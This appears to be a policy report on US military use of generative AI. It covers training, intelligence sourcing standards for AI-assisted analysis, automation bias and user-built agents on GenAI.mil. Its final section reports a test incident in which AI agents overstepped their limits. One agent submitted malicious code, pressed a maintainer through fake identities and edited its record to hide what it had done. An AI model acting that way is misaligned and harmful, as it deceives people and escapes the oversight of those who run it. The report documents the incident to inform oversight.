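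Training reduced the failure rate by about two percentage points. Employees who had recently completed the mandatory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people who saw a lesson spent a minute or less on it, and many closed the page immediately. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click later, but people who finish lessons are probably already more careful.

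The content of the message mattered much more than the training. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but about 31 per cent clicked on one about changes to the holiday policy. A similar pattern is likely with AI. A staff officer who has never invented a source may still leave a chatbot's sources unchecked when a report is due in an hour.

Training had more encouraging results in a smaller German study of employees at a public agency. *An Investigation of Phishing Awareness and Education Over Time* (2020), by Benjamin Reinheimer and colleagues, reports that the employees were still better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones four months after training, but no longer after six. They knew they were being tested, so the result shows that people can learn to recognise a phishing email. The hospital trial shows how little of this skill they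 may apply when they are thinking about something else. The German result also suggests that skills need refreshing about twice a year.

### Less cyber training and more AI training

American policy moved toward less refresher training. On 30 September 2025, Hegseth ordered the services to cut mandatory training that he thought distracted troops from fighting wars. According to TechRadar's *US Department of War reduces cybersecurity training*, his memo also called for less frequent training on controlled unclassified information (CUI), the subject that people uploading documents to GenAI.mil most need to understand.

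The U.S. Army's *PPM CIO-095 Amendment to Army Policy on Cybersecurity and Privacy Training Frequency* (2026), signed on 27 February, drastically reduces how often training is required, to once every five years for cybersecurity and privacy. Leonel Garciga, who signed the memo, told DefenseScoop that the Army had found no difference in cybersecurity outcomes between the yearly course and "other less burdensome forms of awareness". This is plausible, given the hospital trial, although Garciga did not say which outcomes the Army had compared. The finding supports replacing the course with something lighter, which commanders now have to provide.

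Garciga argued that commanders could respond faster than a yearly course could, for instance by training their units immediately when intelligence detected a new kind of phishing. Montgomery doubted that infantry and armour units would do this, because they spend any spare training time on their main mission. Commanders also change posts more often than every five years, so a programme may end when its commander leaves.

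Troops also need to check where a warning came from before passing it on, even if that slows it down. Just after the Iran war began in 2026, a message falsely attributed to U.S. Cyber Command spread through official and unofficial military channels. It told troops to turn off location services and said that several commercial apps were compromised. Nobody has traced it to an enemy, but troops who wanted to be careful passed it on without checking its source. Checking sources is the same skill they need when a chatbot attributes a quotation to a regulation.

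DefenseScoop's *Pentagon eyes 3-year cyber training requirement, overriding new Army policy* reports that, more than a month after the Army's memo, the Pentagon was preparing a memo that would require service members to take the training every three years. Civilian employees and contractors would still take it every year. The Army's rule sets a five-year interval for both soldiers and civilian staff, and neither the Pentagon nor the Army would say directly whether the Army would change it. Under the Pentagon's plan, a lieutenant and a civilian clerk who use the same chatbot would need refreshers at different intervals.

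The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), part of the defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, gave the department one year to add material on the "unique cybersecurity challenges" of AI to its mandatory cyber training. The requirement covers service members and civilian employees, but it sets no minimum length or frequency and doesn't require a test.

The two policies work badly together. If the Army counts the five years from a soldier's last yearly course, a soldier who took it in November 2025 would not have to see the AI material until November 2030. Under the Pentagon's three-year rule, the date would be November 2028. A civilian colleague would wait just as long as the soldier under the Army's rule, but would see the material within a year of its release under the Pentagon's. The December 2026 material on AI would probably be out of date by the time most soldiers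 saw it.

### The Marine Corps course

On 8 May 2026, without waiting for the revised cyber training, the Marine Corps ordered all active-duty and reserve Marines to complete a basic AI course by 31 December. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) describes a single online session of about 45 minutes that introduces the main concepts, shows how AI can support decisions and emphasises "awareness rather than technical expertise". According to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026), the session includes interviews with experts on policy and operational uses. More advanced courses are due in the 2027 fiscal year.

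The order aims for Marines to finish training with an "intrinsic motivation" to keep experimenting with AI in a "risk-informed" way so that they work faster. This goal mainly encourages a habit of using the tools. The order does not require Marines to show that they can check an answer. Units can track only whether each Marine has completed the training, which is noted in the Marine's training record.

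The course could teach Marines the wrong habit. It links to GenAI.mil, which they can open only on a government computer, but they may take the course on a private phone. If they do, the order lets them do the exercises with commercial AI tools, although the U.S. Marine Corps told them in January to move their general-purpose AI use to GenAI.mil. The two instructions are compatible if the exercises contain no official information, but some Marines' first official lesson in AI will be opening a public chatbot on their own phone. The course could avoid this by supplying a practice page with invented documents.

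A single session also cannot keep Marines up to date when the rules change. The data limit for GenAI.mil loosened in November, so what a Marine learned about it in May was outdated before the deadline for taking the course. Teaching Marines where to find the current list of permitted data would be more useful, provided that the Corps also corrects the old message that still contradicts it.

Other parts of the department are building their own courses. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* describes a plan to teach all its personnel basic AI literacy. Mark Gorak, a Pentagon official responsible for the cyber workforce, said in November that AI would become a compulsory part of training for all cybersecurity jobs, according to Vincent (2026) in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*. That workforce has about 240,000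 posts, of which 24,000 are vacant, and does not include ordinary clerks or platoon leaders. On 7 December, almost a year after GenAI.mil opened, the department was still creating "very basic" but required AI training for everyone else, as Graham (2026) reports in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*.

### How many users have had training

The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, offered all employees free GenAI.mil training when the platform opened, designed to build their confidence in using AI. Demand was high, but few of the platform's users had attended a session.

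| Date in 2026 | GenAI.mil users | Training |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.2 million | 26,000 people had completed it |
| June | 1.5 million | 50,000 people had signed up for it |

The March figures, from Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*, show that about 2 per cent of users had completed a course. Emil Michael's June figures show that just over 3 per cent had signed up for one, some of whom may not have finished. Neither set of figures includes the Marine course or the services' own training, so the share of users with some instruction in AI was higher.

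By March users had also uploaded more than 4 million documents, or about 150 for every person who had completed the training. For each upload, someone had to decide whether the document was allowed, and most of those people had probably never practised making that decision. The department did not pause the rollout to train more people. On 10 March, Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported that Google was introducing agents across the Pentagon's workforce of three million.

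Training sessions were full in March and had a waiting list in June, so the shortage of places was not the users' fault. People waiting for training were already using the tools, as the Defense Secretary had instructed them to start immediately.

### What an AI course should practise

Building confidence is a reasonable aim for people who are afraid of the software, but more confidence may do harm in those who already trust it. Seeing it fail is more useful for them. An instructor could give the class a polished two-page memo with ten references, three of them faulty. One might name a regulation that does not exist, another a regulation that the Army has since replaced, and the third a current regulation that contradicts the memo's claim. Students would have twenty minutes to open the references and mark the faulty ones.

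This exercise teaches students that a false citation looks normal. Students who search only for the title will catch the invented regulation but miss the other two false citations, whose titles are real. The score should also count sound references that students reject, because someone who distrusts every reference will get no work done with the tool. The exercise has to use material from the students' own work, because a mechanic can check a wrong torque setting against the manual, but a personnel clerk does not know what the setting should be.

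Another exercise would teach people to decide whether they may upload a document. Students could sort a dozen invented files into "allowed", "forbidden" and "ask first". The files might include an award citation, a list of home addresses, a clinic note, a bomb-disposal procedure marked CUI and an unmarked draft. The instructor would then discuss the files the class disagreed on. If most of a class gets the clinic note wrong, the headquarters that wrote the rule should probably change it.

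The third thing to practise is reporting a mistake. Students would discover that they had uploaded a forbidden file, then find the right security officer's number and call. The exercise takes two minutes, and people who have done it once may hesitate less after a real mistake. The instructor has to be able to tell them honestly what will happen to them when they report one.

All this requires software on which staff can make mistakes without doing harm. Section 1534 of the defence act for 2026 directs the department to set up a task force on AI "sandboxes". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) defines these as isolated, controlled computing environments for experimenting with AI. Training courses could use them if ordinary staff get access.

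Even a good course is not enough to maintain a skill. Sergeants would have to repeat a five-minute version at work, for example by asking one person each week to show the sources for a paragraph. This would also slow the loss of skill that can come from relying on AI. It takes some time, and a commander with 297 days of required training to fit into 256 available days will want to know what to drop. Shortening long videos about the importance of AI would be a good start.

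### How to find out whether it worked

The Marine Corps will know by January how many Marines have finished its course. To find out whether the course changed anything, it would have to compare the work of people who took it with that of similar people who did not.

The waiting list for GenAI.mil training made it easy to test whether the training works. When a class has more applicants than seats, the department can allocate the seats by lottery and train the remaining applicants three months later. Until then, those applicants form a fair comparison group. Inspectors who don't know who won the lottery could then count the false citations in a recent AI-assisted memo from each person.

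The number of memos inspectors need to check depends on how well the course works. Suppose that one in ten memos from untrained staff contains a false citation, and that the course halves this rate. Inspectors would need about 430 memos each from trained and untrained staff to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the course only cuts the rate from 10 to 8 per cent, an effect like the one in the hospital trial, they would need about 3,200 from each group. The department trained 26,000 people in about three months, so even the larger trial was possible.

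The platform's records could show how often each group tried to upload something that the filter recognises, such as a document with a classification marking. A fall could mean that people have learned to be careful or that they have moved to their phones. Reports of mistakes are also hard to interpret, because good training should increase them. The memo check is the most reliable of these measures, and inspectors should repeat it after six months, because the German employees had lost their advantage by then.

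### Training on the transfer test

Training does little to address the first two questions of the transfer test because it does not make a prompt on a private phone visible to others or easier to trace. A sergeant can see who attended a class and how they scored, but not whether they follow the training at home.

Training mainly helps users recognize when they are breaking a rule and helps supervisors judge the result. This works only if the rule is clear enough to teach. No course could have settled whether a corporal may type "sprained knee" into GenAI.mil, because the written rule was ambiguous. Supervisors also need to be trained before their subordinates or alongside them. The Marine order includes officers, but a colonel who has watched the same 45-minute introduction as a private is still not prepared to question a specialist's work.

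The lessons of phone-era courses apply only partly to generative AI. Phishing training teaches people to be suspicious of unusual messages from outside, and some employees mistook the first GenAI.mil invitation for a cybersecurity test. But a chatbot's false figure appears during ordinary work, in answer to the user's own question, on a system that the Defense Secretary recommends. People who click in a phishing simulation learn of their mistake at once, while someone who puts a false figure in a report may never find out, so the classroom has to provide that correction.

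Training can prevent harm, but only if it comes before people use the tool. New Marines have up to twelve months after their entry-level training to take the AI course, which is long enough to form bad habits. A force could instead require users to pass a short test before they get an account on the platform, as the American forces have long required cyber training for network accounts. The test would have to be available online at any hour, because many users would turn to a public chatbot if they had to wait for a seat in a class.

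## Checking and labelling AI-assisted analysis and staff work

Someone who has passed every test on protected data can still do harm by handing in a chatbot's mistake. Experience with phones offers little guidance here, because most phone scandals involved real material, such as a running route, a photograph or a plan, and the harm came from sharing it. An analyst who asks an approved chatbot to summarise twenty reports breaks no secrecy rule, but the summary may be wrong. A false sentence in it looks just like the true ones, and a commander may send out a patrol because of it.

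Blocking websites and logging prompts do little to stop this kind of error. Intelligence agencies have the most developed rules for handling it, because their analysts have always had to rely on people and documents that might be wrong.

### What analysts already owe their readers

The basic rules come from two directives issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, including those of the armed services. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, and separate reported information from their own assumptions and judgements. They must also consider other explanations and tell the reader whether their view has changed since the last product.

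Directive 203 defines the terms analysts use for likelihood. "Likely", for example, means a 55 to 80 per cent chance, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Someone can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Analysts may not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

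ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source, cite the most original source available, and identify it precisely enough for a reader to retrieve it. If a crisis or a unit-level operation leaves no time for this, they may send the product out first, but must reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. They must also keep a record of any source that might disappear, such as "a chat session transcript", for at least a year. The directive dates from 2015, so its drafters had conversations between people in mind, but the phrase also fits a chatbot session.

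Neither directive mentions AI. According to Intel.gov's *IC Analytic Standards*, the Director of National Intelligence reapproved the standards in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared. The standards still work because they govern the finished product, whatever tool the analyst used.

| What analysts must do | How a model's summary can go wrong | What a reviewer must be able to retrace |
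|---|---|---|
| Cite the most original source | It cites an article that only repeats an earlier report | Each claim, back to the passage where it first appeared |
| Describe the source's quality | It drops the warning that an informant spoke second-hand | The informant's access and motives, as the original report gives them |
| State likelihood in fixed terms | It turns "may" into "likely" | The analyst's reasons for choosing the term |
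| Separate information from judgement | It joins a fact and an inference in one smooth sentence | Which statements come from reports and which from the analyst |
| Consider alternatives | It develops only the explanation that the prompt suggested | The other explanations, and the evidence that would favour them |
| Use all available information | It leaves out the one report that disagrees | The full list of documents the model received |

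Omissions are the hardest failures to catch. A reviewer who traces every claim in a summary back to its source will find inventions and distortions, but not a report that the model left out. To find omissions, the reviewer also has to pick a few of the source reports and look for their main points in the summary.

Reviewers can check every claim in a short paragraph, but only a random sample of the claims in a summary of 300 reports. If all 59 claims in a sample prove correct, reviewers can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one claim in twenty in the summary is wrong. Checking that many claims may take a day, so it makes sense only for summaries that many other products will depend on.

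### Rules written for AI

On 2 December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that it also covers output from AI, including generative AI. Pangea Research, a website on intelligence methods, explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source. Readers need to know which model and version the analyst used, and with what prompt and settings, just as they would want to know how an informant came by a story.

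Comparing a chatbot to an informant is useful but can mislead, because an informant may have seen something, while a chatbot that condenses a report adds no information about the world. An analyst who cites only the chatbot therefore breaks Directive 206, which calls for the most original source. The analyst needs two notes, one citing the report for the fact and the other naming the tool that summarised or translated it.

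Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a self-published checklist, adds performance figures and the origin of the training data to what an analyst should document. These suit software that identifies tanks in photographs, because engineers can test it on pictures with known answers. They are a poor fit for chatbots, because suppliers rarely disclose what they trained a commercial model on, and no single accuracy rate covers everything that people ask it. The model's version and the prompt are easier to record, but they may not let a reader reproduce the answer, because the same prompt can produce different text each time and companies withdraw old models. Saving the answer and the documents the model received is more useful.

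The broadest rule is Intelligence Community Directive 505, which ODNI signed on 17 January 2025 and later amended. It holds staff accountable for analysis based on AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject a system's recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. They must also keep AI output traceable to its inputs as far as practicable, and design their systems so that analysts can meet Directives 203 and 206.

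The directive exempts free public AI tools that staff use on the same terms as everyone else and within existing law and policy. It also exempts a department's general AI tools if they are off the intelligence networks and staff do not use them for intelligence. Only its rules on managing risk still apply to these tools. An Army analyst who uses GenAI.mil to write a leave request is therefore exempt from the other rules, but one who uses it to write an assessment is not. Analysts also have to decide for themselves what "substantially influenced" means. It plainly covers a paragraph that a model wrote, but it is less clear whether it covers a paragraph that an analyst wrote after reading a model's summary.

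Agencies are moving towards heavier use. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved in writing it. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), which covers the speech at more length, does not make that claim, and a person may have chosen the question and the sources or reviewed the text. Ellis also promised AI "coworkers" that would help to draft key judgements and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards.

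Checking drafts against the standards is a promising use of AI. Software can reliably find a missing endnote or a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence. A second model could open each cited report and flag claims that don't match it. This would probably catch many errors, though two similar models may misread an ambiguous report in the same way. Using AI to draft key judgements is riskier, because busy readers act on them and an analyst who starts from a model's version may never form an independent view.

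### How readily people accept a wrong answer

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how people use AI advice in a military task. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and let them change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result only suggests what troops might do. Even so, short introductory courses could move people from slight distrust of AI to relying on it too much.

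In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, asked civilians in a simulated drone operation to decide whether a briefly glimpsed target was an enemy. The researchers then had a robot agree or disagree at random, which made its advice worthless. When it disagreed, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to about 50.

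In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Friso Selten and colleagues gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers tended to follow advice that matched their own first judgement, and explanations of the advice made no difference to their trust. For intelligence work, this is a different danger from simple obedience. An analyst who already expects an attack will probably question a summary less closely if it points to one.

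In the closest test of written analysis, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business case in which a detail in the interview notes changed the meaning of a spreadsheet. About 84 per cent of those working without AI reached the right recommendation, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those who used GPT-4. Current models would probably solve that case, but it remains relevant that skilled people gave worse answers when the tool was persuasive and wrong.

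Human reviewers can be overconfident too. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman reports asking nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners to estimate the probability that various statements, mostly about world affairs, were true. Statements to which they gave a 90 per cent chance were true less than 60 per cent of the time. The study did not involve AI, but an overconfident reviewer will tend to pass an overconfident draft. This is a good reason to make reviewers open the sources instead of asking them whether the text seems right.

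How often models get sources wrong depends heavily on the task. In a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31 per cent of the answers, and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. The journalists tested consumer versions from the first half of 2025, so today's rates are likely to be lower.

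A lower error rate does not make AI output easier to check. Suppose a clerk uses ten AI summaries a day. If one in ten contains an error, the clerk will come across about one a day and stay alert. If one in 200 does, the clerk will come across about one a month and will probably have stopped looking by then.

A simple way to reduce over-reliance on AI is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the AI's explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A force that wants analysts to write down their own estimates first will therefore have to require it.

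### Evaluations, reports to Congress and court filings

Staff officers outside intelligence have no equivalent of Directive 206. Evaluations and award citations carry no endnotes, so a reader cannot tell whether a soldier led an ammunition detail or only took part in it. The soldier being evaluated sees the form but has little reason to correct exaggerated praise.

Prose polished by a chatbot also makes evaluations less informative. For *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on a freelancing website. Before chatbots, a letter tailored to the job was a sign of effort, and employers paid more for it. Once anyone could generate such a letter, it was no longer a useful sign. Galdin and Silbert estimated that without this sign, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more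 often. Promotion boards have other evidence, such as ratings. The US Army, for example, lets senior raters put fewer than half of their officers of a given grade in the top category. But the comments help boards choose among people in the same category. Raters should therefore write down the facts before using a chatbot to improve the prose, and include events that a second person can confirm.

Reports to Congress contain many more checkable facts. The five-hour report that Emil Michael praised is a gain only if the five hours include verification. If the report had 60 figures and confirming each with the office responsible for it took four minutes, checking alone would take four hours.

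Governments have already published reports with false references. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited at least seven studies that did not exist. The White House blamed "formatting issues". That October the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 after its report to an Australian ministry was found to contain invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Outsiders found the errors in both reports because they could read them and look up the citations. A classified annex to a Pentagon report has far fewer readers, and most of them cannot search for its sources.

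Courts have the best defence against invented citations, because an opposing lawyer has good reason to look up each case. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed hundreds of similar cases worldwide. Most well-documented examples come from civilian courts, but GAO, which also rules on protests over federal contracts, including military ones, dismissed a company's case in September 2025 after the company had repeatedly cited decisions that did not exist.

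In a court-martial, the other side can catch errors if it has time to check. Most staff work has no opposing side, so a headquarters can give a second officer an hour to find what is wrong with an important document before the commander signs it.

### Who labels, and what the reader learns

The AI platform, the author or the person who signs the document can label AI-assisted work. A platform can stamp everything it produces, but the stamp disappears if a user retypes the text, and it cannot show how much the user later rewrote. Authors know how they used AI, and the Army's 2024 memorandum advises them to label AI-assisted documents. The signer has to rely on what the author discloses.

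Staff have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments and found that people put less trust in those who disclosed using AI. A captain who labels AI-assisted work honestly may therefore look lazier than one who does not, unless the commander labels documents too.

Suppose that 100 memos reach a headquarters and ten contain a serious error. If all 100 are labelled "prepared with AI assistance", each labelled memo has a one in ten chance of containing an error, so the label does not help the reader decide which to check. Now suppose that staff label only the 20 memos in which a model supplied facts or conclusions, and that these include eight of the ten with errors. The reader can then check the labelled memos first, because 40 per cent of them contain an error, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest.

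Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false headlines carried warnings, people believed the unmarked ones more. Labels on AI-assisted work may likewise make readers less careful with an unlabelled memo whose author hid a chatbot's part in it. So the labelling rule has to be narrow enough that honest people follow it, and supervisors have to ask for sources whether or not a memo is labelled.

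A useful label describes what the AI did and how staff checked the result. The US Geological Survey, a civilian science agency, asks its staff to disclose the type of tool, its version, its purpose and the extent of its use. Armed forces could also ask who compared the result with the sources. Readers can judge the risk from a label such as "AI translated two documents; a linguist checked both", but not from "AI-assisted", which could describe anything from a corrected comma to an invented conclusion.

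Saved records could hold more information than any label. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, points out that finished products usually leave out the alternatives an analyst considered and the doubts about sources. It argues that AI tools could record these steps in a searchable log. That would help an investigator after a failure. A commander with ten minutes still needs the short version, and a log of the steps a model displayed doesn't prove that the analyst thought about them.

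### Which skills people must keep

One argument for limiting AI is that people lose skills they stop using. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths. When doctors there worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The study compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Armed forces must also consider that an enemy can cut the network. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because satellite positioning might fail in a war.

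One argument is that forces should protect the skill of checking and let the skill of drafting go, because commanders never needed elegant paragraphs for their own sake. Research on pilots gives this some support. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues, reports on 16 airline pilots who flew a simulator with the automation switched off. Their handling of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. This trouble was linked to how much they let their minds wander when the automation was flying.

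The dispute is mainly about whether people can learn to check work without first learning to draft it. The evidence on beginners is discouraging. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower on the exam, which they took without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

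A new analyst also learns by defending a draft to a senior colleague, who asks why one report outweighs another. If a chatbot wrote the draft, the analyst may not be able to answer. Armed forces could reasonably require trainees to write assessments unaided until they can defend them, and let experienced analysts use a chatbot if they still do an occasional assessment without it. Clerks who write award citations don't need this training, but they do need to know the facts about the person.

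### One paragraph, from prompt to signature

In a hypothetical case, a division commander wants to know whether a neighbouring country's 12th Engineer Regiment is about to cross the Kesh River. Sergeant Ames, an intelligence analyst, has a satellite imagery report, an informant's report, a local news article and last month's assessment. Before opening the chatbot on the classified network, Ames checks that the system is approved to hold all four documents and writes down a first guess that an exercise is more likely than an attack. Ames then asks the chatbot for a summary that cites a source for every sentence, and for at least two explanations of the regiment's activity.

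The model returns this:

> The 12th Engineer Regiment has moved 14 bridging trucks to the Kesh River and is highly likely to cross this month, according to three independent sources.

Ames opens the originals. The image shows 14 trucks, but they are at the Orlen depot, 30 kilometres from the river. The informant had heard about a crossing exercise from a cousin who is a driver in the regiment, but the summary left out the word "exercise". The news article quotes an unnamed relative of a driver, who may be the same informant, so Ames cannot treat the three sources as independent. No report supports "highly likely". The model also did not give the requested second explanation, although last month's assessment records that the regiment practised a crossing in each of the past two springs.

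Ames then separates what the reports contain from what they suggest, chooses the likelihood terms without the model's help, and asks the chatbot only to shorten the result:

> On 3 March a satellite image showed 14 bridging trucks at the Orlen depot, 30 kilometres from the Kesh River (1). An informant with second-hand access reported plans for a crossing exercise this month (2). We judge that the regiment is likely to hold an exercise in March, as it did in each of the past two years (3). It is very unlikely to attack across the river this month. We have low confidence in both judgements, because our only report of the regiment's plans is second-hand. Trucks moving to the riverbank, or deliveries of artillery ammunition, would raise our estimate of an attack. Last month we judged the chance of an exercise to be roughly even.

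Captain Osei has ten minutes to review the paragraph. Osei opens the imagery report, because the distance from the river matters most, and asks Ames what would have to be true for the attack explanation to be right. Ames answers that the trucks would have to be hiding a larger move, and that nobody has photographed the regiment's other depot since February. Osei sends the paragraph back, asking Ames to add a sentence about this gap and request a new image.

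Osei then signs. The label reads "AI summarised three reports; the analyst checked every statement against the originals". Ames saves the prompt, the faulty first draft and the documents in the unit's file, where they must stay for at least a year. If the regiment attacks after all, investigators can find out whether the error came from the reports, the model or the two people who approved the text.

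## AI agents that act for their users

A faulty summary does no harm until somebody acts on it, so a reviewer like Captain Osei has time to stop it. AI agents can remove this chance for review because other software carries out the model's output directly. An agent may send an email, delete a file or order a part before anyone has read the output.

Since March 2026, anyone with a GenAI.mil log-in has been able to build an AI agent. On 10 March, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) announced Agent Designer, a Google tool that turns a plain-English description into a working agent without programming. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* offered the tool to all three million personnel and said they could share their agents with teams "for immediate deployment".

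### How a soldier builds an agent

Suppose Staff Sergeant Moreno orders vehicle parts for a maintenance company and wants an agent to place the weekly order. The steps below follow Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview* and its companion pages, which describe the commercial version under its current name. The Pentagon may have turned off some of these options.

Moreno starts by typing that the agent should read the list of broken trucks every Monday, look up the part numbers and prepare an order. Gemini turns this into a first version of the agent, with written instructions that Moreno can edit. The instructions don't cover what to do when a part is out of stock, because Moreno hasn't thought of that possibility.

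Moreno can then add data by switching on sources that the organisation has connected, such as a shared folder, and by uploading files, such as a spreadsheet of part numbers. According to Google Cloud, the software loads uploaded files into the model's working text on every turn, up to 800,000 tokens, or very roughly 600,000 words. An outdated spreadsheet will therefore affect every order until somebody replaces it.

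An administrator decides which data and tools agents may use, and Moreno chooses from those. The agent can suggest an order if it has permission to read the stock system, but it needs permission to write to the ordering system to place one.

Moreno tries the agent in a preview window, then presses "Create". From then on, the agent runs when somebody types a request or on a schedule. It works through its steps until the order is ready. Depending on how Moreno built it, the agent then leaves the order as a draft, waits for a person to sign off, or submits it.

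A new agent is private. Google Cloud's *Agents overview* explains that administrators can let users share agents with colleagues or groups, and can choose whether each request needs approval. Once Moreno shares the agent with the supply room, five other people can run it, though they may never have read its instructions.

### Half a million agents

By mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, personnel had built over 103,000 agents and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions, an official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. A session is one person using one agent once. Use was then about 180,000 sessions a week, according to the official, which is below the average since the launch and fewer than two sessions per agent. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, so many of the others were probably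 idle.

In May the Department of War said users had built hundreds of thousands of agents. By November the total was above half a million, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google. The same page says that users built over 40,000 agents in the first week, when Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, had expected a handful. These figures count agents built, and nobody has published how many are still running.

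Some of the most popular agents only draft routine staff papers, such as reports on the lessons of an exercise, and a person is supposed to review them. The checks for AI-assisted staff work can catch these agents' mistakes. Agents that can send messages, delete data or make purchases need further checks, and the public figures do not count them separately.

The official told Breaking Defense that the department's security authorisation, which covers unclassified work, proves that the system meets "rigorous security controls". That authorisation is a judgement on the platform and does not assess whether Moreno's instructions are good. In September Stanley said that the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents, but the worry Harper quotes is about a shortage of computing power, not supervision.

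### Where phone-era discipline stops working

An airman who films a bunker and posts the video commits a single act, at one time and on one device. Investigators may struggle to identify the airman, but once they do, they know whom to punish and for what. An AI agent shared by several people makes it harder, in a number of ways, to determine who is responsible for an act.

Moreno writes an agent's instructions in May, and the agent may place a bad order at two in the morning in October. Jack Teixeira was an airman whose supervisors could watch him, but nobody is at the keyboard during an agent's scheduled run.

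Several parties may also have shaped the order, and each may have acted sensibly. Moreno wrote the instructions, a colleague changed a line, an administrator connected the ordering system, a clerk kept the spreadsheet and Google replaced the model.

The builder may also have left. American service members usually change posts every two to four years. If people in uniform built half of the 500,000 agents and move every three years on average, about 83,000 agents lose their builder each year. Civilians leave too. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, spoke of a "workforce constraint" after the department lost some very good people through its resignation programme, and presented AI as a way to cope. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* quotes him as saying that staff were "pressurized to use it". An office that builds agents because it is short of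 people also has few people left who know how the agents work.

Criminal law can deal with people who deliberately misuse an agent. For accidents, a prosecutor has to find someone who neglected a duty. When several people each played a small part, it may be impossible to prove that any one of them was negligent enough to be convicted.

### A test that reached real people

Besides following bad instructions, an agent can do harmful things that no instruction asked for. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a cybersecurity puzzle on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

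In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

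Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone; it took these steps while trying to solve the puzzle. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had made the puzzle look unsolvable by permitted means, but agents also used means that weren't permitted in runs where they had what they needed. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A supply room might similarly keep using an agent after the person who built it has left.

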